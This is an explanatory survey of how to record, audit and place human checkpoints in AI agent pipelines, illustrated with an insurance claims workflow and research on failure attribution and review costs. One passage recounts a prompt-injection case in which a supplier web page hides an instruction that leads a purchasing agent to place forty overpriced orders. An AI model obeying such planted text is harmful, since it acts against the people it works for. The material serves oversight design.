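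Records are much more useful if they include what each step received as well as what it produced. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected full records of 220 failed agent runs, with the instructions, the inputs and outputs of every step, the tool logs and the system's design. An AI investigator correctly named the step where the error began in 30% of runs when it had the full record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without either the inputs or the general information about the system. When it had the full record and could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it was right in 33% of runs.

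### A workflow view compared with a chat view

A complete record helps only if people can make sense of it. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a diagram makes this easier. Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a finished run into a graph whose boxes are operations and whose lines show data passing between them. A user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs.

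Twenty people who use AI agents at least weekly each reviewed two or three runs of office tasks, such as screening CVs. The chat view showed the prompt, a progress checklist and the results, and the workflow view also let participants open the graph. Each participant used both views, on different tasks. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that everyone with the same task saw the same mistake.

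Participants answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with the graph and 57% without it. With the graph, they also judged more often that the task had gone wrong.

| Error in the run | Noticed in chat view | Noticed in workflow view |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted a fictional location on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
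| Prompt left out the separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent added old customer reviews again instead of only new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All sessions | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. For instance, the missing book list appeared as a missing branch. The graph helped little with the fictional location, because participants had to doubt a fact in the CV itself. The repeated customer reviews appeared as a missing line between two boxes, but most participants overlooked it. The misread invoice resembles the fictional location. A graph of the claim looks the same whether the extracted total is $2,400 or $4,200, so a handler would still have to open the invoice.

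Participants who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the results, noticed the error in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the results noticed it in 1 of 10, and neither of the two who looked only at the graph noticed it. These figures don't prove that comparing sources helped, because careful people may be more likely to compare them.

A larger problem is that every run in the study contained an error. The 65% and 30% are therefore detection rates, and a participant who rejected every run would have scored 100%. The graph may also have made people more suspicious of correct runs, but the study included none, so it could not measure this.

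### How well AI finds the faulty step

Tracing failures by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts label 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. The labelled runs became Who&When, the first benchmark for *automatic failure attribution*, in which a program identifies the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The best accuracy in the study was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

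The benchmark counts an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In the running example, changing $3,900 to $2,100 at the calculation step would have corrected the claim, but so would reading the invoice properly at the earlier extraction step, so the extraction step is responsible. Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to a later reviewer's step if the reviewer had the job of catching the error and could still have done so. An insurer needs to pick one rule before it counts failures, because the same claim could be recorded as a failure of the extraction model or of the handler.

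Newer results are better, especially on short runs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent commercial models directly for the faulty step. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built DuoTrace, which first filters the record for unusual steps. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on their own benchmark, TRAVERSE. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures from much longer runs.

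| Test | Average length | Best performer | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 9 steps | DuoTrace with an existing attribution method | 59% |
| Who&When, long runs | 29 steps | FAMAS, which reruns the failed task | 41% |
| TRAVERSE, software | 28 steps | Best of six leading models | 27% |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | 33 steps | Best of six leading models | 32% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | Method built for long records | 24% |

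FAMAS, a 2025 method that DuoTrace's developers included for comparison, reruns the failed task repeatedly to rank suspicious steps. It needs the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have. Among models asked directly, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long runs, with 39%, but that figure is uncertain because it apparently comes from only 28 runs, of which Opus 4.8 got 11 right. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used all 58 long runs in the benchmark and reached 33% without the correct answers, by tracing how information passed between steps (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*). Random guessing gets 4%. The LongRCA figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and stronger models might do better.

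Errors are also harder to trace when the cause is further upstream. In *DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that trace faults in data, GPT-5 found the cause 88% of the time when it was one link upstream and 67% when it was three. Weaker models tended to stop about one link too early. In the claims pipeline, such a model would find the $3,900 in the calculation but not trace it back to the reading of the invoice.

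Finding where an error began is hard partly because people disagree about the answer. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but an exact match may be too strict a target for runs this long. A claims pipeline with five distinct steps leaves much less room for disagreement.

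Training a model specifically to find where an error began can help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the leading models did. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of a small Qwen model identified the faulty step in 48% of short runs, compared with 13% for the model's own answers. This suggests that models' internal activity contains relevant information that is missing from their answers.

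Models trained to find where an error began can learn shortcuts. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a benchmark whose creators had planted an error in each run. In one of its agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in almost every run. Models trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most nine points. As a safeguard, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes counting an attribution method as useful only if it beats rules such as "always pick the last step".

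An insurer could accept automatic attributions only when their confidence scores are high. In *VERSE* (2026), attributions with a confidence score above 0.85 covered 45% of runs and were 95% accurate. The runs contained planted faults, so real failures may be harder to attribute. Jarmak recommends storing the automatic attribution as a proposal, separate from the attribution a person signs. He also advises ruling out a faulty test or environment as the cause of an apparent failure before blaming an agent.

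### Situations with too few records

Even if an insurer keeps perfect records of every run, it may have too few cases of a particular kind to know how reliable its pipeline is there. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, call the share of a workflow that falls into such rare situations its *blind-spot mass*. For a chosen minimum number of cases τ, it is

*B*(τ) = (logged steps in situations that occur fewer than τ times) / (all logged steps).

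Suppose an insurer has logged 1,000 decisions, of which 900 concern burst pipes, 60 fires and 40 lightning strikes. With the threshold τ at 50, only lightning strikes are too rare, so the blind-spot mass is 4%. An agent also has to choose what to do next, so a second measure counts each combination of situation and next action. Suppose handlers paid 870 of the burst-pipe claims, sent the other 30 to the fraud team and paid all 60 fire claims. The 30 referrals are then too rare as well, and together with the 40 lightning claims they bring the blind-spot mass for decisions to 7%.

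Pal and Bhattacharya applied both measures to a multinational's purchasing log, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. They described each situation by its current activity, item type, invoice-checking rule, value, and whether a person or software was acting. This gave 668 situations and 3,262 combinations of situation and next action. With τ at 1,000, the blind-spot mass was 4.6% for situations and 12.5% for decisions. Describing situations by activity alone lowered these figures to 0.2% and 3.2%, so a coarse description can make a log look far more complete than it is.

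The choice of τ matters as much. With τ at 50, the blind-spot mass for decisions was only 1.7%. Fifty cases may be enough to show what usually happens next, but an estimate of a 95% success rate from fifty cases would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. A thousand cases would narrow that margin to between one and two points.

Pal and Bhattacharya tested whether the log could predict an agent's performance by building a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases. The agent passed a step to a person if the situation was rare, involved a lot of money, or had led to many different actions. Otherwise, it took the most common next action. On the remaining cases, its accuracy for single steps differed from the prediction by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

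The agent did much worse on whole cases than on single steps. At one setting, its own choices matched the log 64% of the time. It handled 42% of cases without passing anything to a person, but only 16% of all cases had no human involvement and no mismatch. A stricter setting raised the share of cases with no mismatch in the agent's own steps from 50% to 56%, but also raised the average number of human interventions from 2.3 to 3.0 per case.

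The test counts an action as correct if it matches what the company did next, so an agent would score well for repeating an old mistake and lose points for finding a better action. Blind-spot mass has the same limitation. If an insurer has wrongly rejected 10,000 slow-leak claims, its log contains plenty of cases but is still a poor guide to how the next claim should be decided.

### What recording costs

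Storage is cheap for a pipeline like this one. The text of a forty-page claim file takes about 120 kilobytes, so keeping a copy with each of the five steps takes about 600 kilobytes. A million claims would take about 600 gigabytes, which costs roughly $12 a month at typical cloud prices of about two cents per gigabyte. Scanned images take far more space, but the insurer can store each document once and link to it from each step's record.

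Long agent runs can produce much larger records. An agent often receives its entire history at every step. If the log stores that full input, its size grows with the square of the number of steps. For a run of 156 steps of equal length, that log takes nearly 80 times as much space as one that stores only the new text from each step.

Privacy is harder to manage because the inputs that Chen and colleagues found useful for tracing failures also contain names, addresses and bank details. European data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it, but a wrong payment may go unnoticed for months. Masking the sensitive fields reduces the risk but can destroy evidence. If the log replaces every account number with the same asterisks, nobody can see that the payment went to the plumber. Replacing each number with its own code would keep the two accounts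 distinguishable, but someone would have to protect the key that links codes to numbers.

The most common difficulty may be the length of the run. Half the failures in LongRCA Bench continued for at least 48 steps after the original error, so an investigator has many later steps to look past. DuoTrace reduces the reading by keeping only the most unusual fifth of the steps and those directly connected to them. This raised the share of correctly identified steps by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six attribution methods, and from 16% to 30% for GPT-5. However, the filter could remove an error that looks normal, such as a neatly formatted but incorrect total of $4,200.

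Faster methods avoid having a language model read the whole record. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps without generating text, which took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. Human reviewers usually find an overview with links to the details easier to use than a raw log. A claims handler could see the five outputs on one screen, each linked to the page of the file it came from, and open the model's full log only when those were not enough.

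## Where to place checkpoints

A handler takes 20 minutes to review every step of the claims pipeline and four minutes to review only the result. An insurer could also have handlers review every few steps. If wasted effort is the only concern, a short calculation gives the number of steps each review should cover.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a review costs *c* and finds every error, each step fails with a small probability ε, and redoing a step costs *r*. The costs can be in minutes or dollars. With a review every *k* steps, reviewing costs *c*/*k* per step. When a step fails, the pipeline has to redo that step and everything after it up to the review. The failure can come anywhere in the stretch, so on average it spoils about half of the *k* steps. The total cost per step is therefore

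*c*/*k* + ε*rk*/2.

Longer stretches lower the first term and raise the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

*k* = √(2*c*/(ε*r*)).

Long scientific computations use the same rule to decide how often to save their state. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, which on average is half the interval between saves. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives the best interval as √(2*C*μ), where *C* is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between errors. This is Young's formula, which Daly later refined to include recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains.

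In the running example, a review takes 4 minutes, a step fails 5% of the time and redoing it takes half a minute, so the best spacing is √(8/0.025), or about 18 steps. The pipeline has only five steps, so time alone justifies at most an end review. The AI spends an average of only about 22 seconds per claim redoing work (0.25 errors × 3 outputs × 30 seconds), so a four-minute review takes more time than it could save by reducing rework.

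| Change to the running example | Best spacing |
|---|---|
| None | 18 steps |
| Each step fails 1% of the time | 40 steps |
| Each step fails 10% of the time | 13 steps |
| A review takes 20 minutes, including the wait | 40 steps |
| The handler corrects each spoiled output herself, in 2 minutes | 9 steps |
| Each step takes 10 minutes to redo | 4 steps |

The insurer can use the rule with rough figures. If the error rate is four times the estimate, the best spacing is only half as long, and using a spacing twice or half the best one raises the combined cost by just 25%. The rule also works well here even though its derivation assumes that errors are rare. About 60% of 18-step stretches contain an error, but allowing for repeated failures only replaces ε with ε/(1 − ε), which gives a spacing of 17.4 steps.

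The factor of 2 depends on knowing where the error began. If nobody knows, the pipeline has to redo every step since the previous review, and the best spacing falls to √(*c*/(ε*r*)), or about 13 steps. Good records therefore allow less frequent reviews. The rule also assumes that every review costs the same. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) notes that the corresponding assumptions fail for programs whose tasks branch, and leaves open whether the formula is accurate when only the affected tasks run again.

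The rule counts only wasted effort and assumes a perfect reviewer, so an earlier check may still be worthwhile if escaped errors do harm. In the running example, an end review costs about $29 for each additional correct claim. Adding a review of the first step, also with an 80% detection rate, costs about $470 for each further error it stops if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, it costs about $930. Either amount is too much to spend preventing a $100 mistake but reasonable for an $1,800 overpayment.

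Better detection can be a stronger reason to add a checkpoint before the end. Suppose the end reviewer catches half the errors because she has four minutes to check five outputs. If a second four-minute review after step 3 raised the detection rate to 70%, the success probability would rise from 88% to 93%, at a cost of about $85 for each additional correct claim.

### What factories learned about inspection

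Since the 1960s, manufacturers have studied where to place inspections in a production process. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) reviews 58 papers on where and how much to inspect. Inspecting unfinished parts costs more than inspecting only finished products, but rejected parts are cheaper to scrap and their faults are easier to trace.

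The founding paper, Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), showed that the cheapest plan always inspects either every item or none at each stage. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* found the same for factory batches under certain conditions. If every inspection costs the same and every item is equally likely to be faulty, total cost changes linearly with the share inspected, so it is lowest at 0% or 100%. Claims handling often meets neither condition, because each extra review lengthens the queue when handlers are busy, and a risk score can separate doubtful claims from safe ones.

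*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* treats choosing inspection points as finding the shortest route on a map. Each possible stretch between two inspections is a road whose length is the expected cost of that stretch. A 30-step pipeline with a compulsory final review has more than 500 million possible plans but only 465 possible stretches, so a computer can find the cheapest plan almost instantly. The method also works when steps differ in reliability or cost, which the square-root rule cannot handle.

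If reviews in the claims pipeline are perfect and cost $4 each, and each spoiled output costs $2 to correct, a single review after all five steps brings the total to $5.50 per claim. The cheapest plan with two reviews costs $8.90. Reviewing the first step saves four corrections, or $8, for each error found. If reducing rework were the only benefit, the first step would have to be wrong half the time for its review to pay for itself.

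Of the 58 papers in the survey, 32 assume that inspectors never make mistakes, but *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* found that, under certain conditions, known error rates significantly change how many inspection stations a factory should have and where they should go. Variation in an inspector's performance around a known average made little difference. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, which also allows for mistakes, found that the best policy at each stage usually has a single boundary between inspecting and not inspecting.

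Some practical rules from this research need no calculation. *When to Inspect!* summarises a list by K. Tang and J. Tang, who advise inspecting after steps that often produce faults, before costly steps, and before steps that hide faults. In the claims pipeline, the calculation step hides a misread total. A reviewer can easily compare $4,200 with the invoice, but the $3,900 left after the subtraction appears nowhere in the customer's documents.

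### When users should check an agent

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to people supervising AI agents. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, participants usually followed the same cycle: they looked at the result (confirm), searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake (diagnose), told the agent what to change (correct), and waited while it repeated the remaining steps (redo).

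The model finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected time this cycle takes. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. Let *C*, *D*, *F* and *R* be the times to confirm a result, inspect one step, explain a correction and redo one step. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, the expected remaining time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *p*^(*j* − *i*) × *B*(*j*) + Σ *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *p*) × [(*m* − *i*)*D* + *F* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *B*(*m* − 1)].

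The sum covers every possible location *m* of the first error, from step *i* + 1 to step *j*. *B*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, with the best choice of later checks. If all the steps up to *j* are right, the user continues from *j*. If the first error is at *m*, she inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. She then continues from *m* − 1, the last step she knows is right.

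A *dynamic program* solves this by working backwards from the last step, which always has a check. For each earlier step, it finds the best next checkpoint, reusing the answers it has already computed for later steps. The method allows the success probability and times to differ from step to step. In one simulation with 16 steps, four steps in the middle succeeded only 75% of the time, and the program placed more checks among them. In another, where all steps were equally reliable, it placed a check after nearly every step when *p* was 70% or lower, and only one at the end when *p* was 99%.

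The square-root rule gives similar results if *r* includes the time to inspect a step. In the image-editing simulation, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing it takes 10. With these times, the rule spaces checks about 4 steps apart at 91% reliability and about 12 apart at 99%. In a 16-step task at 99%, using one check takes slightly less time than using two.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and played the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). Participants did each task once with the model's checkpoints and once with only a check at the end. The two versions had different content, but the error was in the same place.

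| | Change in completion time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.5% |
| Shopping | −17.4% |
| Image editing | −7.5% |
| Overcooked | −15.6% |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

The average time fell from 265 seconds to 229. Participants spent more time confirming in total but less on diagnosis, and the agent had less to redo. Each confirmation took 38% less time because participants had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

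The 13.5% probably overstates the average time saving in practice, because all 144 pairs of trials behind it contained an error. At the error rates in the researchers' model, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks could only slow those runs down. If an error-free run loses as much time as one with a late error, the average saving drops to about 7.5%. However, first errors would occur early more often than in the experiment, which would raise the average saving.

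The simulated agents had fixed speeds and error rates, so the study could not test how well the model works when its estimates are wrong or change over time. The model also assumes that users always judge a result correctly, but participants in the initial study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. If a user wrongly approves step 4, the model treats steps 1 to 4 as correct from then on, and the user will search for the mistake in the wrong place.

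The experiment compared the model's schedule only with an end check, so it does not show how much the exact positions matter. Zhou and colleagues examined this in simulations that placed checks at random, and found that the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random policy. When steps are equally reliable, the number of checks seems to matter much more than their exact positions.

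### Which steps do the most damage

*Sherlock*, the system by Ro and colleagues that keeps working while an AI reviewer checks earlier output, also decides which steps to check. The researchers used *fault injection*: they damaged one step on purpose and measured how much worse the final answer became. They changed the step's instructions, removed some of the information it received, or replaced its output with a faulty one. They matched the mix of faults to the frequencies an earlier study had found in real failures. They did this in more than 100 workflows and collected over 15,000 run records.

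Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least because later steps could often correct them, but middle steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable. The number of later steps that used an output made little or no difference. The placement algorithm therefore puts the last step at the top of its ranking, followed by the first step and then the others, sorted by their number of inputs. If the budget allows *k* checks, the algorithm picks the top *k* steps.

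The budget matters because AI verifiers can be slow and expensive. Some run the model several times and take a majority vote, while others have models debate an answer. In the tests by Ro and colleagues, checking a single output took up to 28.9 times as long as producing it without a check, and cost up to 53.2 times as much. The most expensive verifier was not always the most accurate, and in some cases verification lowered accuracy. *Sherlock* therefore trains a small model to choose a verifier for each step by weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the cost.

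*Sherlock*'s methods increased accuracy by an average of 18.3% over no verification, and verification cost 26.0% less than with a competing method that searches for good workflows. *Sherlock* also saves running time, but only because the pipeline continues running during checks, so that saving is not evidence about placement. In a separate comparison with the same budget and verifiers, *Sherlock*'s placement gave more accurate results than random or evenly spaced checks.

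That comparison is the best direct evidence that placement matters, but two of its three benchmarks had also supplied workflows for the fault injection. It used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to do the tasks, so a stronger model might gain less from verification.

*Sherlock* gives priority to checking the last step, while intermediate checks in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues helped most with early errors. Zhou and colleagues minimise the time needed to reach a correct result. They always include a final check, assume that it catches every error, and assume that no later step repairs a mistake. An early error then takes the longest to fix because the agent has to redo the most work. In *Sherlock*, Ro and colleagues maximise the accuracy of the final answer with a limited number of checks, so catching an error that a later step might repair is less urgent than catching one that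 goes straight to the user.

The table ranks the steps of the claims pipeline by each of the two measures, assuming each later step has a 10% chance of repairing an error.

| Step with the error | Outputs to redo after an end review | Chance that the error remains without review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract facts | 5 | 66% |
| 2. Match the policy clause | 4 | 73% |
| 3. Calculate the amount | 3 | 81% |
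| 4. Draft the letter | 2 | 90% |
| 5. Issue the payment | 1 | 100% |

A check also covers different work in the two studies. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, a user verifies everything since the last checkpoint, so a second check in the claims pipeline would go near the middle, after step 2 or 3, to avoid a long stretch between checks. In *Sherlock*, a verifier examines the output of a single step, and the second check would go on the extraction step. The number of inputs would not help rank the middle steps, because each step in a simple chain has only one.

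*Sherlock*'s low ranking of middle steps is reliable only to the extent that later steps repair errors. If an insurer's later steps see only the previous step's output, and not the original documents, the insurer should not rely on them to correct a wrong policy clause.

### Errors that a final reviewer cannot see

A final check may also miss errors that were easier to see earlier. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *pAI-Econ-claude*, describe this problem in a system of AI agents that helps economists develop theories. If an agent chooses the wrong family of models, or assumes in a proof without saying so that a number is positive, the finished work still looks sound. Both mistakes are easiest to catch when the agent makes the choice and the alternatives are still in view, so each stage of the system writes a file that the researcher can inspect.

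*Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?* (Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints in health-technology assessment, which judges whether a medical treatment is worth paying for. Experts classified 40 of 100 intermediate outputs as wrong, including 14 with material errors. The outputs came from an AI-assisted process covering ten cancer-treatment scenarios.

| Review | Errors left | Material errors left |
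|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 14 |
| Final output only | 24 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 14 | 0 |
| Each decision-critical stage | 0 | 0 |

For these figures, the researchers decided in advance which kinds of error each checkpoint could catch, then counted the errors that would remain. They did not measure how well reviewers perform. The perfect score for stage reviews means only that every error was of a kind that at least one checkpoint was assumed to catch. The study also did not measure the experts' time. All the authors work for Evalueserve, which sells research and analytics services, so they may have an interest in showing that expert review is valuable.

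Even so, planning checkpoints this way takes little work. An insurer could list its past errors and ask at which points a competent handler would have had the information to notice each one. The value of extra checkpoints also depends on how serious the errors are. Under the study's assumptions, final review missed more than half of the errors but only one of the 14 material ones, so an organisation that worries mainly about serious mistakes would gain little from the extra checkpoints.

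### Before an action that nobody can undo

The square-root rule assumes that the pipeline can redo a spoiled step at a known cost. As *r* grows, the best spacing shrinks. If a mistake is impossible to undo, the check has to come before the action, but as late as possible. For example, a handler who reviews the payment order just before the bank receives it can catch errors from all five steps, including a wrong account number in the order, which a handler who approves the claim after the calculation cannot catch.

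Zhu and colleagues extend this principle to decisions that are reversible but very difficult to change. Their system places human checkpoints according to how hard a decision would be to change later. In economic theory, the hardest decision to change is the equilibrium concept, the definition of a stable outcome, because every later result depends on it. The system always stops there until the researcher chooses one. There is less need to guard against an exaggerated interpretation because the researcher can correct it at any time.

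A test on five tasks compared the system's papers with papers from ordinary sessions with the same model. Two evaluators, who did not know which paper was which, preferred the system's paper in four tasks. The average severity of failures fell from 1.58 to 1.16. In the fifth task, both preferred the ordinary paper because the system had oversimplified an important mechanism. The test was small, and it compared the whole system with an ordinary session, so it cannot show whether the placement of the human checkpoints caused the improvement.

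Builders reached similar conclusions long before AI. A National Academies report on inspection treats work as critical to quality if it takes a lot of labour to repair or is likely to be inaccessible later. For example, a pipe joint is easy to inspect until someone tiles over the wall.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting software services, and found that most passed a model's output to outside services without an explicit human review. The workflow files do not show how much damage the resulting actions could do, so some of the missing reviews may be harmless. By contrast, one invoice-tracking workflow in the study looks for duplicates and compares each invoice with a database. If the match is ambiguous, it messages a person and waits for a decision.

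Software can detect some missing reviews before a workflow runs. *Agentproof* (2026) converts workflows from four popular toolkits into graphs and checks whether any path reaches a sensitive action without passing a human gate. The check took less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. Missing gates were common in the 18 workflows tested, but the researchers picked these by hand, so the result does not show how common the problem is elsewhere. The tool can confirm that a handler must approve every payment, but not that the amount is right.

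### Reviewing where someone will learn

A review can also improve later work by giving the reviewer practice or by producing a correction that improves the AI. Most inspection plans ignore this benefit. Mandroli and colleagues point out that removing defective products does not improve the process that makes them. They found a separate body of research on placing sensors to trace the causes of defects, which overlaps little with the research on inspection planning.

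*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models a workflow with three stages, each with its own AI and human specialist. Four cases arrive each period, and a case succeeds only if all three stages are right. The organisation has time to review one stage of one case per period. Each AI starts at 60% accuracy and can improve to 75%, then 90%. Each specialist initially corrects 40% of the errors she reviews and can improve to 65%, then 90%. A review has a 25% chance of improving the specialist, and a successful correction has an 80% chance of improving the AI.

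The best policy nearly always reviews the stage with the least accurate AI and, if two AIs are equally accurate, chooses the stage with the more capable specialist. The same gain in accuracy helps more at a weaker stage because the pipeline's success probability is the product of the stages' accuracies. Raising one stage from 60% to 75% multiplies that probability by 1.25, while raising another from 75% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.2. A more capable specialist is more likely to produce a correction from which the AI can learn. Once all the AIs have reached 90% accuracy, reviews are no longer worthwhile.

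Over 30 periods, a simple rule based on these priorities produced 10.85% more value, after review costs, than choosing stages at random. It was about 9.5% better than the best timetable fixed in advance, because it could respond to what each AI had learned. When the AIs could not learn, the advantage over the timetable almost disappeared, even if the specialists still improved.

These results come from calculations, with no real reviewers or AI systems. The stages can also run in parallel, so the model leaves out how errors spread along a chain. It assumes the organisation always knows how accurate each AI and specialist is. Real corrections may also improve the AI less than the model assumes, especially if nobody records them. The claims pipeline's steps are already 95% accurate, which is above the model's ceiling. An insurer would therefore gain little from such reviews until it added a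 new type of claim or changed the AI model.

Early reviews can also show how much checking an agent needs. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate of each step's reliability and updating it after every success or failure, so that checks become less frequent if the agent performs reliably. One participant compared this with supervising a new employee. The experiment did not test the idea. One practical problem is that if the insurer stops reviewing the extraction step because it has been reliable, the insurer also stops collecting the evidence that would show when the step gets worse.

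## Deciding how much oversight a workflow needs

An insurer that has found the best places for its checkpoints still has to decide how many are worth paying for. A review is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs:

(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* > *c*,

where 1 − *p* is the chance of an error, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss from an escaped error and *c* the cost of the review. In the claims pipeline, a $4 review of one step prevents an error in 4% of claims (0.05 × 0.8), so it pays only if an escaped error costs more than $100. An end review with the same detection rate covers all five steps, so it pays above about $29, including rework.

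Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version of this test for outputs that differ in how likely they are to be right. If an output is right with probability *q*, and a reviewed output is still wrong with probability *r*, review pays when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

With *r* at 1% and *L* at $100, the cutoff is 95%, the break-even point above. The cutoff rises to 98.8% for an $1,800 error and falls to 91% for a $50 error, so one confidence threshold cannot suit both the invoice total and the wording of the letter. The formula treats *r* as fixed, but *r* usually falls as outputs improve because the reviewer has fewer errors to miss. If she never introduces errors into correct outputs, the cutoff for an $1,800 error is 99.7%.

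The loss, *L*, is often the hardest of these figures to estimate. It has to include what the customer loses. A wrongly refused claim of $2,100 appears as a saving in the insurer's accounts, so a test that counts only the insurer's losses would never justify checking refusals.

### When errors spread to later actions

The basic test assumes that each error does damage only once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives an example of repeated damage. A purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to treat a rival supplier as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

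Their model lets an agent take a share *a* of its actions without review. If a review costs *c* and an isolated unreviewed action does expected harm *h*, the cost per action is

*c*(1 − *a*) + *h*·*a*(1 + β*a*).

The factor β measures how strongly unreviewed errors feed later unreviewed actions. When β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing, as in the factory inspection plans. When β is positive, each additional unreviewed action does more harm than the one before. Leaving slightly more unreviewed saves *c* but adds *h* + 2β*ha*, and the two are equal at

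*a*\* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*).

The agent needs no review if this value is above 1, and every action needs review if it is below 0. Darapaneni and colleagues work through three cases with β set to 1.5. The table adapts them to the claims pipeline, where a review costs $4 and the chance of error is 5%.

| Harm relative to review cost | Loss per error | Best unreviewed share | Cost at that share | Cost with no review | Cost with full review |
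|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $24 | 78% | $2.91 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.8 | $64 | 8% | $3.97 | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| Above 1 | Above $80 | 0% | $4.00 | Above $10.00 | $4.00 |

The book describes the harm in the first case as a third of the review cost. The formula gives 67% for that ratio, but the book reports 78%, which fits a ratio of 0.3.

Finding the exact optimum saves only a few cents in either of the first two cases. Choosing wrongly between full review and no review costs far more, and whether errors spread can change which choice is wrong. Assuming a perfect reviewer, as the model does, full review becomes cheaper than no review at a loss of $80 when errors don't spread, and at $32 when β is 1.5.

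Nobody has measured β for a working agent, and Darapaneni and colleagues present the model as conceptual. An insurer still has some control over β, for instance by leaving unreviewed claims out of the examples it shows its agents.

Pal and Bhattacharya offer a cost formula that an insurer could fill in from its own log. The total is the sum of a small cost for each automated decision, a larger one for each decision sent to a person, and a penalty for each automated decision that is wrong. The insurer can use the frequency of each situation in the log to estimate the cost of an escalation rule before adopting it. The formula does not account for errors that spread to later steps.

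Darapaneni and colleagues also borrow a rule from information security that spending on protection should not exceed about 37% of the expected loss. That rule suits protection that a firm can buy in small amounts with diminishing returns, and a single review isn't that kind of protection. A $4 review that prevents $5 of a $6.25 expected loss is worthwhile, even though it costs 64% of that loss.

### Losses too rare to price

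All these formulas need a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for the worst errors. Suppose a fault in the payment step could cost the insurer $50 million. A $4 review of each claim that catches 80% of such faults breaks even if the fault occurs once in ten million claims, but prevents an expected loss of only 40 cents per claim if it occurs once in 100 million. The insurer would need about 30 million claims without such a fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million. Some failures have no estimated probability at all because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents work without step-by-step instructions and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance.

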